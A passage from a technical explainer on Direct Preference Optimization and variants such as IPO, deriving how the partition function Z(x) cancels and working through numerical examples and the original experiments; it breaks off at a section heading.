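# Direct Preference Optimization and its variants, and how each handles the normalising term

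## Background: preference data, rewards and the normalising term

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF fits a separate reward model to the judgements, then trains the language model by trial and error to score well on that reward model. DPO replaces both steps with minimising a single loss on a fixed dataset. Many variants have followed, and much of the difference between them is in how they treat the normalising term, or partition function, Z(x), which already appears in the mathematics of RLHF.

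### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model gives every possible response y to a prompt x a probability, π(y|x). It assigns probabilities one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and their product is the probability of the whole response. Training on Internet text makes the model give high probability to text that resembles it, whether or not that text is good. Preference data add information about which responses are better.

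A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Developers collect comparisons rather than grades because, according to Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, comparisons demand less mental effort from annotators and produce more consistent labels. One dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses and a label for the one a human preferred. Labels can also come from a machine. For a controlled test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and used a sentiment classifier to rank them, which gave six pairs per opening.

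People disagree about such comparisons, so a model of preferences has to be probabilistic. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It assumes that each response has a numerical reward r(x,y), and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a coin toss. A difference of 1 gives a preference probability of 0.731, and a difference of 2 gives 0.881. Human raters behave at least roughly like this. When Rafailov and colleagues had several people judge the same pairs of summaries, the raters agreed with one another 65% of the time where the two systems were close in quality and 87% of the time where one was clearly worse.

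The assumption is still strong, because a single number per response rules out circular preferences, and a single reward function cannot represent the preferences of two groups of annotators who want different things. The formula also uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change any prediction. Rewards learned from pairs therefore have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt.

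### Fitting a reward, then maximising it with a penalty

RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good demonstrations. This becomes the reference model, π_ref. The first stage trains a reward model, typically a copy of the reference model with an extra layer that outputs one number, by minimising

−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

averaged over the pairs. This is ordinary logistic classification: the loss is small when the chosen response gets a much higher reward than the rejected one.

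The second stage trains the language model itself, now called the policy and written π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, explains that maximising only the average reward of the policy's responses fails even with a perfect reward function and unlimited exploration, because the best possible policy then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Korbak argues that a full distribution is useful even for a task like summarisation, where a single best answer may be all anybody wants, because it carries information about the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often poor.

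The remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one prompt is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

with the sum running over all possible responses and log meaning the natural logarithm. The logarithm inside the sum, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), is the log-ratio, and it will come up constantly. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is also lopsided. The policy's own probabilities weight the sum, so a policy pays heavily for often producing text that the reference model would almost never produce, and pays much less for giving up something the reference model used to say.

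The second stage then maximises, on average over prompts,

E_{y∼π_θ}[r(x,y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The symbol E stands for an average over responses drawn from the policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly departures from the reference model are penalised, so a small β permits larger changes. The penalty preserves variety. Rafailov and colleagues stress that it also keeps the policy's responses similar to the reward model's training data, because the reward model is accurate only on such text.

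### The best possible policy

This objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt, allow π to be any probability distribution over responses, and write both parts of the objective as one average:

E_π[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] = −β E_π[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)))].

The denominator on the right looks like a probability distribution, except that it need not add to one. Dividing it by its own sum repairs this. Define

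Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

With these definitions the objective becomes

−β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x).

The first term is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. The second term does not depend on π. So π* maximises the objective, and the maximum value is β log Z(x).

The best policy, π*, is the reference model's distribution with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescaled to sum to one. Korbak reads this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and π* as the posterior. He also argues that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for the problem, since reward maximisation without the KL term degenerates while other ways of matching a target distribution work well. The algebra doesn't require that conclusion, but it does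 establish that π* is fully specified before anyone picks an algorithm for reaching it.

As an example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and β = 1.

| Response | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref × exp(r) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 3.776 | 1 |

Here log Z = 1.329. Response B overtakes A because its reward is higher, but A keeps more than a third of the probability because the reference model gave it a higher probability. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.534 and a KL divergence of 0.205 from the reference model, and the difference equals log Z. Leaving the reference model unchanged would score 1.1. Always answering B would get the full reward of 2 but incur a KL penalty of log(1/0.3) = 1.204, for a net score of 0.796, which is lower than the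 unchanged reference model's score.

Changing β moves the optimum between these extremes. At β = 0.5, response B has probability 0.808. At β = 5, its probability is only 0.356, and A is still the most likely response at 0.485. Adding 10 to all three rewards multiplies Z(x) by exp(10/β) but does not change π*. The size of Z(x) therefore means little unless the zero of the reward scale is fixed.

### Why Z(x) is out of reach

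The sum is quick to compute for three responses but infeasible for real text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens, and every term in the sum needs one evaluation of the reference model and one of the reward model. Even with responses of only ten tokens, the sum has about 10^47 terms.

A language model covers the same immense set of texts but doesn't have to sum over them, because it normalises locally. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which takes a sum over only 50,000 items, and the product of these normalised probabilities gives a normalised distribution over texts. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) contrasts this with reweighting whole texts, which produces an unnormalised distribution with a global constant Z. A reward model scores finished responses,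 so spreading its score correctly over the individual tokens would require knowing the rewards of all possible continuations from each point, which is infeasible for the same reason as computing Z.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) note in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* that knowing the normalising term Z lets one compute the probability of a given text but provides no way of generating texts from the target distribution. They also note that the ratio of two texts' probabilities can be computed without Z. DPO relies on this fact when it compares two responses to the same prompt.

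### Three meanings of "normalisation"

Papers on preference training use the word for three different things, and mixing them up leads to false claims about which methods "remove" Z(x).

The partition function Z(x) normalises the optimal policy. It depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy being trained, so it stays fixed throughout training.

The model normaliser Z_θ(x) belongs to a distribution that someone builds from the current policy. Chen and colleagues define

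p_θ(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp(β log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]) / Z_θ(x),

where μ is a proposal distribution, meaning one from which it is practical to draw samples, and Z_θ(x) is whatever constant makes p_θ add to one. This formula resembles the one for π*, with the scaled log-ratio in the place of the scaled reward, but the numbers differ. Take the three responses again, with β = 1 and a μ that gives each a probability of one third. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, every log-ratio is zero and Z_θ is exactly 1. Once the policy has reached π*, Z_θ is 0.981. With the reference model as the proposal, Z_θ equals 1 for every policy, because the sum reduces to the policy's own probabilities. Z(x) is 3.776 in all these cases.

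Length normalisation divides the log-probability of a response by its number of tokens. Long responses have low total probabilities because they multiply many factors below one, and some DPO variants correct for this by using the average log-probability per token. For example, a 20-token response with log-probability −30 has a higher total than a 60-token response with log-probability −60, but a lower average (−1.5 against −1.0). The divisor is not a partition function, because it involves no sum over alternative responses and the resulting scores do not define a distribution that sums to one.

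### Estimating Z before DPO

RLHF as usually practised avoids computing the sum. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) shows that log Z drops out of the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π*) because it multiplies a term whose average under the policy is zero. Rafailov and colleagues point out that subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward would still make the gradient estimates less noisy, and that practitioners have approximated this correction with a learned value function or with the reward of one human-written response.

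A parallel line of work specified a target distribution first and estimated its constant by importance sampling. If P(y) is the unnormalised target and q is any distribution that covers it, then

Z = Σ_y P(y) = E_{y∼q}[P(y)/q(y)],

so one can draw texts from q and average the ratios. In the three-response example, with the reference model as q, each draw of A, B or C contributes 2.718, 7.389 or 1, and the long-run average is 3.776. A handful of draws can land far from it.

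Khalifa and colleagues used this identity in distributional control, a method for making a model satisfy conditions such as always including a certain word. Their target was the original model's distribution restricted to texts that meet the condition, so Z is the probability that a text sampled from the original model does so. They needed Z to measure how close the policy had come to the target, and kept a running average of its estimates throughout training. They did not need it for the gradient, because a single constant only rescales the step size.

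Each prompt has its own normalising constant, Z. In *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) therefore estimated Z separately for each prompt during training, using a batch of responses sampled for that prompt. In a translation task where number words had to be translated as digits, this raised the share of compliant outputs from 0.6% to about 70%. A version that used one constant for all prompts, and so computed biased gradients, did much worse.

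Go and colleagues extended the approach to a family of divergences, and their extension covers the reward-based target π*. For some of these divergences, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, Z sits inside a nonlinear function, so an error in Z distorts the update as well as rescaling it. Their estimates of Z converged to the true value in a test with GPT-2, a small model by later standards. But most of their targets involved no prompt, so every sample from the run could improve the same estimate. A preference dataset with 170,000 prompts has a separate Z(x) for each prompt, and usually only two responses from which to estimate it.

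## Deriving and computing the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimal policy to give the reward. In this form, Z(x) adds the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt, so subtracting one response's reward from another's removes it. This takes only two responses, which would be too few to estimate Z(x).

### From the optimal policy to the loss

The derivation starts from the optimal policy for a reward r:

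π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x),

and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

On its own this is no help. The right-hand side still contains Z(x), and nobody has π* to begin with. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, which is

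r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log[π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] + β log Z(x) − β log[π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] − β log Z(x).

The two Z(x) terms cancel exactly, because Z(x) depends only on the prompt and both responses answer the same prompt. The probability of the preference becomes

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(β log[π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The optimal policy is still unknown, so DPO puts the trainable policy π_θ in its place and adjusts θ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. This means minimising

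L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])],

where the average runs over the preference pairs in the dataset. It is the loss that RLHF uses for its reward model, with β times the log-ratio standing in for the output of a separate network. That quantity is the implicit reward. Fitting it to the labels also produces the policy that is optimal for it, namely π_θ, so there is no second stage.

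The three-response example, with β = 1 and log Z = 1.329, confirms the algebra.

| Response | True reward r | Implicit reward, log(π*/π_ref) | Implicit reward + log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.329 | 1.000 |
| B | 2 | 0.671 | 2.000 |
| C | 0 | −1.329 | 0.000 |

The implicit rewards are all 1.329 too low, but in both columns B's reward is 1 higher than A's and 2 higher than C's, so the preference probabilities are the same.

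### What the cancellation depends on

The normalising term cancels only if the two responses share a prompt and the preference model depends only on the difference between their rewards. Comparing a response to prompt x with a response to another prompt x′ would leave β log Z(x) − β log Z(x′) in the formula. Rating a single response would leave all of β log Z(x), so methods that train on single responses need another way to handle it.

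*DPO Unchained* (2025) extends the derivation beyond the Bradley-Terry model and the KL penalty. There, a Lagrange multiplier, which forces the policy's probabilities to sum to one, replaces log Z(x). The multiplier is the same for both responses, so it also cancels.

The cancellation also works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best of K responses, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. Numbering the responses from best to worst, the probability of a ranking is

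P(y₁, y₂, …, y_K | x) = Π_{k=1}^{K} exp(r(x,y_k)) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} exp(r(x,y_j)).

With K = 2 this is the Bradley-Terry model. Substituting the formula for the reward multiplies every exponential by exp(β log Z(x)), which cancels within each fraction. The ranking B, A, C has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486 with either the true rewards or the implicit ones. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners use the ranking version far less than the pairwise one, and Rafailov and colleagues split their ranked film-review continuations into pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes RRHF and PRO, two ranking methods from about the same time as DPO. Both score a response by its average log-probability per token and have no reference model in the loss, so Z(x) never arises.

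### Equivalent rewards and Theorem 1

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a term f(x) that can depend on the prompt but not the response. Adding such a term changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy, so finding that policy does not require knowing which of the equivalent rewards generated the data.

Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that writing rewards as log-ratios excludes none of these classes. If β is positive and the reference model gives every response a positive probability, each class contains exactly one reward of the form β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where π is a probability distribution over responses. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this reward. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the class, and by the formula for the reward it equals β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

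There cannot be a second such reward. If two rewards of this kind differed by f(x), their distributions would satisfy π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β). Both distributions sum to one over all responses, so exp(f(x)/β) = 1 and f(x) = 0.

The distinguishing property of this reward is that its partition function equals one. With r̂ for the implicit reward of the current policy,

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = 1.

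This is true for every prompt and at every step of training. A language model normalises each token prediction with a softmax, which guarantees it, so nobody has to compute the sum over complete responses. If the true rewards in the example were 11, 12 and 10 instead of 1, 2 and 0, log Z would be 11.329 and DPO would still arrive at −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329.

DPO loses the level of the reward, which can matter if the implicit reward is reused as a score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a case in which the "prompt" is an engine's mileage, low or high, and the "response" is to keep the engine or replace it. With β = 0.5, the implicit rewards are 0.761 below the true ones at low mileage and 0.101 above them at high mileage. Implicit rewards can therefore rank responses to one prompt, but a comparison across prompts also depends on the unknown values of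 Z(x). The constraint also prevents a policy from raising the implicit reward of every response at once. The average implicit reward over responses drawn from the reference model is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is never positive and is −0.229 in the example.

### When the network cannot represent the optimum

Theorem 1 allows π to be any distribution. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can represent only some distributions, and therefore only some implicit rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the true reward is not among them, DPO finds the representable reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by how often it occurs in the data. The result therefore depends on which comparisons were collected, even with unlimited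 data and a correct preference model.

Their example has the same reward differences as the table above. The reference model gives A, B and C one third each, and a single parameter θ makes the policy's probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising A's probability relative to C's therefore lowers the probability of B, the best response. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises θ to fit them. Gopalan and colleagues prove the effect for large β, but it also occurs at β = 1 with only A–C comparisons. In that case θ becomes 1, the probabilities become 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.845. Maximising the penalised reward directly would lower θ instead.

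A one-parameter policy is far simpler than a language model, so we can't tell from the example how large the error is in practice. Gopalan and colleagues also tested a modified loss, AuxDPO, whose extra variables let the fitted reward leave the representable set. On language-model tasks, AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. This is some evidence that the problem occurs outside toy cases, though the researchers who ran the tests also proposed the fix.

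### The gradient and its weight

For a single pair, let u be the margin, meaning the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(u), and its derivative with respect to u is −σ(−u). The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they vanish on differentiation, and the gradient is

∇L(θ) = −β E[σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) (∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x))].

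A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) weights each pair by the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected response is preferred. The weight is therefore near 1 for pairs that the model gets badly wrong and near 0 for pairs that it gets right by a wide margin.

In an invented example with β = 0.1, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected response −110.

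| Stage | log π_θ, chosen | log π_θ, rejected | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −120 | −110 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Early | −119 | −113 | 0.1 and −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.513 | 0.401 |
| Later | −118 | −128 | 0.2 and −1.8 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

Every DPO run that starts from its own reference model begins with a loss of log 2 = 0.693 and a weight of 0.5, whatever the data. A different first value usually means there is a set-up error. If the margin had moved to −2 instead, the loss would be 2.127 and the weight 0.881. The loss depends only on the margin, so lowering both log-probabilities in the "later" row by 15 would leave its loss unchanged. In real runs, the probability of the chosen response often falls.

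The weight also determines where training should stop. Suppose the true reward difference is 2, so that 88.1% of annotators prefer the chosen response and 11.9% prefer the other. At a margin of 2, each majority label pushes the margin up with weight 0.119, and each minority label pushes it down with weight 0.881. Given how often each label occurs, these updates cancel, and the policy is at the RLHF optimum with an average loss of 0.365. The updates can cancel only if the pair is labelled repeatedly, or at least if many similar pairs have conflicting labels. For one pair with one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

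Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, without the weight. On summarisation, the model trained this way produced a few words followed by "when" repeated dozens of times, and they dropped the method from the larger experiments. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without a weight that shrinks, training can always reduce the loss further by making the rejected response less likely.

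The "early" row shows a different problem, which is that the policy still gives the rejected response about 400 times the probability of the chosen one even though the loss has fallen. This happens because DPO measures movement away from the reference model, which strongly favoured the rejected response. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues from such cases that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the RLHF-optimal policy prefers the chosen response.

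They are right that a falling loss doesn't guarantee the right ordering, but the conclusion about equivalence does not follow. The formula for the reward is an identity, and it holds whichever response π* prefers. It implies

log[π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x)] = log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] + (r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))/β.

For the pair in the table, a true reward difference of 0.5 gives −10 + 5 = −5, so the RLHF optimum also favours the rejected response. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe it as the correct trade-off between reward and KL penalty. They propose adding a constraint, which changes the objective. A smaller β or a better reference model can correct the ordering without changing the objective.

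### Running DPO

In the original procedure, developers draw two responses to each prompt from the reference model and have people label the better one. Most developers now reuse existing pairs or generate them by machine. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common practice of having a strong model judge other models' outputs, and two approaches to choosing which models supply those outputs. The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, mixed in responses from the model under training. In 2025, the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 developers took chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, on the theory that the contrast within a pair matters most. Z(x) cancels wherever the responses come from, but their source affects which reward differences the data can determine, because the loss contains no term for responses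 that were never compared.

The next step is to fix the reference model. If a supervised fine-tuned model generated the responses, that model is the natural choice, and training starts from a copy of it. Often it isn't available. For example, Rafailov and colleagues did not have the model that produced the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. In that case they recommend fine-tuning an available model on the chosen responses alone, by maximum likelihood, and using the result as both the reference and the starting point. This brings the reference closer to the distribution that the data came from. When training has several DPO stages, *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) uses the model at the start of each stage as the reference for that stage. For evaluation it uses the original model as the reference, because margins against different references are not on the same scale.

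β has to be chosen by experiment. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The default is still 0.1 in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for the DPO part of the open-source training library TRL. The developers of the Arabic-centric *Jais 2* (2026) models also settled on 0.1 after a search, with over 200,000 pairs. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched between 0.01 and 0.3 for DPO on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A margin of 2 takes a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios at β = 0.1 but only 4 at β = 0.5.

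Computing the loss for a pair requires four numbers: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. Each is a sum over the tokens of the response, not the prompt. Standard DPO does not divide this sum by length, as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) specifies, and it averages the loss over the pairs in a batch. Some developers do divide by length. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025) divides each log-ratio by the length of its response and sets β = 5, which for 100-token responses is equivalent to β = 0.05 in the standard loss.

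The reference model never changes during a stage, so one can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset before the first update and then remove it from memory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the saving at half of peak memory. Hugging Face turns off dropout in both models by default. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so with it on, identical models would give different log-probabilities, and the first loss would not be exactly 0.693.

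DPO typically uses low learning rates. Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 and raised the learning rate from zero to 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 steps. Hugging Face keeps 10⁻⁶ as the default and suggests about 10⁻⁵ when training only adapters, which are small sets of added weights. *Olmo 3* reports 7 × 10⁻⁸ for its 32-billion-parameter model, while *Jais 2* reports 4 × 10⁻⁵, more than 500 times as much, so searching for a rate is better than copying a published one. The amount of data is also worth tuning, because *Olmo 3* reports that performance rose up to a point that depended on the task, and further training then made it worse.

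### The original experiments

The experiments in the 2023 paper used models of up to 6 billion parameters and compared DPO mainly with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The cleanest experiment used film reviews. The policy, GPT-2-large, received the first two to eight tokens of a review and had to continue it with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure exactly the trade-off that RLHF is supposed to optimise, between reward and KL divergence from the reference model.

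"Direct Preference Optimization" reports 22 training runs that varied how far each method could move from the reference model. DPO used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO used target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12. The paper records average reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of KL, even against a version of PPO that had access to the true reward. DPO and PPO have the same objective here, so the gap reflects how well each optimised it, and PPO's results depend heavily on implementation. The task was also unusually favourable to DPO, because the texts were short and the labels always agreed with a single reward function.

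For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the resulting models' summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. PPO was much more sensitive to temperature, and at high temperatures its summaries could be as bad as those of the GPT-J base model, while the quality of DPO's declined less. They had hardly tuned β, so DPO might have done even better.

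A lead of four percentage points is small enough for the choice of judge to matter. In a human study to check the result, 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, compared summaries from DPO at temperature 0.25 with summaries from PPO at temperature 0. They preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. If those judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 64%, but the uncertainty is greater because most comparisons were judged by two people each.

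GPT-4's judgement of the same comparison depended on how the prompt was worded. When asked only which summary was better, it chose DPO's 47% of the time, which would make PPO the winner. When the prompt also asked for conciseness, the figure was 54%. Rafailov and colleagues reasonably used the second prompt for their main results, because its win rates were closer to the human ones overall. However, this means the 61% and 57% come from an evaluation in which the wording of the prompt could reverse the ranking.

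They then gave the same two policies news articles to summarise, without further training. At temperature 0, DPO beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons and PPO in 26%. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO kept its lead on this unfamiliar text even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit prompts.

The dialogue experiment has the weakest baseline. With Pythia-2.8B as the starting model, DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the chosen responses in the test data. For PPO, the team had only a publicly available model trained on the same dialogues, and found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia model. As a rough stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 responses per prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better with a small fraction of the computation per query.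 GPT-4 was the only judge here, and it made some plain mistakes. For the question "what is 7 plus 2", the dataset's preferred answer was 11. GPT-4 called that accurate and marked down DPO's reply, which rambled but correctly gave 9.

Rafailov and colleagues left open whether DPO would work on much larger models. *Olmo 3* partly answers this with DPO runs at 32 billion parameters on 200,000 preference pairs. The original paper also reported an advantage over reinforcement learning, but several later comparisons found DPO slightly worse.

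## Choosing a different loss for pairs: IPO, REBEL, CPO, ORPO and SimPO

DPO removes Z(x) by using only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. DPO applies a logistic function to that difference, but Z(x) would cancel with any other function of it. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) and REBEL use a squared error and keep the reference model, so Z(x) cancels exactly as it does in DPO. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), ORPO and SimPO drop the reference model, which saves memory but weakens or removes their connection with the KL-penalised objective.

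From here on, h is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one. DPO's margin is βh and its loss is −log σ(βh).

### IPO and near-certain preferences

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses and a share p of them prefer the first. DPO's loss is lowest when the margin h satisfies βh = log(p/(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. If everyone prefers the first response, the loss has no minimum, and training can always reduce it by widening the margin.

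Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that when one response in a pair is always preferred, the best policy under DPO's loss gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The penalty for leaving the reference model is therefore weakest on the pairs with the most one-sided labels.

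Preference labels are often more one-sided than the opinions of the people they represent. If 80% of people prefer a response, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single annotator's label is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suspect that RLHF suffers less from this because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite and the KL penalty effective. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. Stopping training early helps, but the loss still pushes the model towards the same extreme policy.

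IPO changes the reward instead. It scores a response by g(x,y), the probability that an annotator prefers it to a rival drawn at random from the distribution that supplied the dataset. The policy maximises the average of g minus β times the KL divergence, so the optimum has the familiar form

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(g(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is now the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(g(x,y)/β) over all responses. Subtracting one log-ratio from the other removes it:

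log[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − log[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] = (g(x,y₁) − g(x,y₂))/β.

Since g lies between 0 and 1, this difference cannot exceed 1/β. The definition of g does not rely on the Bradley-Terry model, so it also covers circular preferences.

Annotators supply labels and not values of g, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that labels are enough. One regresses the difference in log-ratios on 1/β when the first response of a pair wins and on 0 when it loses. Each labelled pair counts once in each order, with errors (h − 1/β)² and h². Their average is, up to a constant, the IPO loss:

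L(θ) = E[(h − 1/(2β))²].

The target for the margin βh is always 1/2, so the target for h is 5 at β = 0.1 and 1 at β = 0.5. Where annotators disagree, the minority labels have a target of −1/2, and the margin that minimises the loss is p − 1/2.

| Share preferring the first response | DPO's best margin | IPO's best margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.386 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 0.40 |
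| 99% | 4.595 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no limit | 0.50 |

With two possible responses, a uniform reference and unanimous annotators, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of 0.512 at β = 10, 0.622 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. DPO pushes this probability towards 1 at all three values of β.

A value of β that works for DPO will usually be wrong for IPO. In the earlier example, the reference probabilities of responses A, B and C were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1 and rivals drawn uniformly from all three, DPO's optimum is 0.360, 0.587 and 0.053, while IPO's is 0.485, 0.357 and 0.158, which stays much closer to the reference.

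The experiments in the IPO paper use only three or four possible responses and no language model. In one, the data contained a single label for each pair among three responses, and the labels were consistent with a single ranking. As the algebra implies, DPO moved all the probability to the top response at every β, while IPO stayed near the reference when β was large.

A four-response example is less convincing. The fourth response beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth 75% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 IPO favours the fourth response and DPO the first. But if every pair is equally common, the minimum of DPO's loss ranks responses by total win rate, so a fully trained DPO policy should also favour the fourth, which has the highest.

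### What a fixed target leaves open

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same target for every pair. A target of 1/2 is too high for pairs whose true reward difference is smaller and too low for pairs whose difference is larger. The effective target adjusts when each pair has several labels, as the table shows, but with one label per pair it can adjust only through the similarity between different pairs.

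A policy can reach zero IPO loss and still prefer the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a pair stays wrongly ranked if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability. In the earlier DPO example, the reference model favoured the rejected response by 10 units. At β = 0.1, IPO would reduce this gap to 5 units and stop, leaving the rejected response about 150 times as probable as the chosen one.

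IPO also controls only the ratio between the two probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that this does not keep the policy close to the reference. DPO has the same weakness. An example in the appendix of the IPO paper has three responses and a uniform reference, but the data compare only the first two responses. With unanimous labels and β = 1, the policies (0.415, 0.252, 0.333) and (0.062, 0.038, 0.900) both minimise the IPO loss, although the second puts 90% of the probability on a response that nobody judged.

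Drawing both responses from the current policy would expose such a drift, because annotators, or a model trained to imitate them, would then evaluate the neglected response. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that IPO becomes self-play in this online setting. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that is the best reply to itself when each player is subject to a KL penalty.

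### Logistic, hinge and squared losses as one family

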